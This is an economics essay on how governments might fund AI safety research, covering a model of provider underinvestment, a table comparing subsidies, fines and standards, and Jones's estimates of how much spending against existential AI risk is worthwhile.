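The provider may do too little training because it pays for the training before it bargains with customers over fees. With a fixed subscription fee and equal bargaining power, it recovers half of what its customers gain. Suppose training costs $10 million and is worth $1.5 million to each of ten businesses. The total benefit is $15 million, but the provider would receive only $7.5 million, so it doesn't do the training. With 20 businesses, it would receive $15 million and go ahead. Charging by the token makes the problem worse, because higher fees lead businesses to use the model less.

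The businesses tend to do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer model lowers a business's costs and lets it take customers from its rivals, whose losses it ignores. This can partly or fully offset the provider's weak incentive, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

A subsidy can leave safety unchanged if it goes to the wrong company. Suppose each business wants 100 units of safety training in total. The provider supplies 40 and each business adds 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's supply to 70, each business cuts its own contribution to 30, and the total is still 100. Subsidising the provider improves safety only if it supplies more than 100 units. Below that level, the government would have to subsidise the businesses to improve safety.

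Tsoy compares subsidies with fines for accidents and with minimum safety standards.

| Policy | Effect on safety | Effect on profits | Public cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for accidents | Improves | Fall | Enforcement |
| Minimum standard for businesses' systems | Improves if stricter than what they already do | Can rise or fall, and businesses may stop using AI if it is very strict | Audits |
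| Minimum standard for the provider's model | Improves only if high enough to exceed the existing total | Can rise if moderate, but the provider may leave the market if it is very strict | Audits |
| Subsidy to businesses | Improves if they do their own safety training | Rise | Subsidy |
| Subsidy to the provider | Improves if businesses do no safety training of their own | Rise | Subsidy |

A moderate standard for the provider can raise the industry's total profit even when it leaves safety unchanged, because one round of shared training replaces work that every business was doing separately. A subsidy to the provider can do the same, and the government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that gain.

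These results don't show how much of the best achievable welfare a subsidy recovers. Tsoy's main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, the externality a government would most want to correct. The model also assumes perfect enforcement, which favours fines and standards over subsidies.

### The case for subsidies

Subsidies still have advantages over a compute tax. Every developer can use a published safety technique, including those in countries that would never agree to a tax, whereas a tax may drive computing abroad. But governments face a problem similar to the one companies face, since each would pay the whole cost of its subsidy and receive only part of the benefit. Joint funding reduces this problem, and the Alignment Project's supporters include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia.

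A subsidy also doesn't require an agreed estimate of the danger, and some of the research it funds could make better policies possible. Arbel argues that researchers don't yet know enough to write good safety standards, and that techniques developed with public support could later help courts decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. Research on testing could be especially valuable because, in the earlier example of five AI systems, even a rough charge for risk gained far more than a compute tax if officials could tell which systems used a safety technique. If subsidised research made such a charge workable, part of the difference should count as a benefit of the subsidy.

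### How much would be worth spending

Governments now spend tiny sums compared with estimates of what would be worthwhile. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending about 5 percent of GDP a year could be justified, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk.

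In Jones's fuller model, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is worthwhile in most of the cases considered, even if people place no value on future generations. One percent of US GDP is roughly $300 billion, more than 5,000 times NIST's AI budget. Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario* reports higher figures for some of Jones's cases. The best level of spending is 5.9 percent of GDP if it can remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5 percent if people also value the lives of future generations.

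At the same value of life, saving all 340 million Americans would be worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of a catastrophe that killed them all by one in 3.4 million. By this test, the extra 20 cents or so that it costs society to raise each dollar hardly matters. It is harder to tell whether the programme reduces the risk at all, and $1 billion of product development relabelled as safety research would fail the test.

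Jones's figures also don't show that governments should spend the money on research. The calculation begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP, mostly in lost economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The same reasoning could justify a compute tax or a limit on capability research that slowed the economy, if the policy reduced the risk enough.
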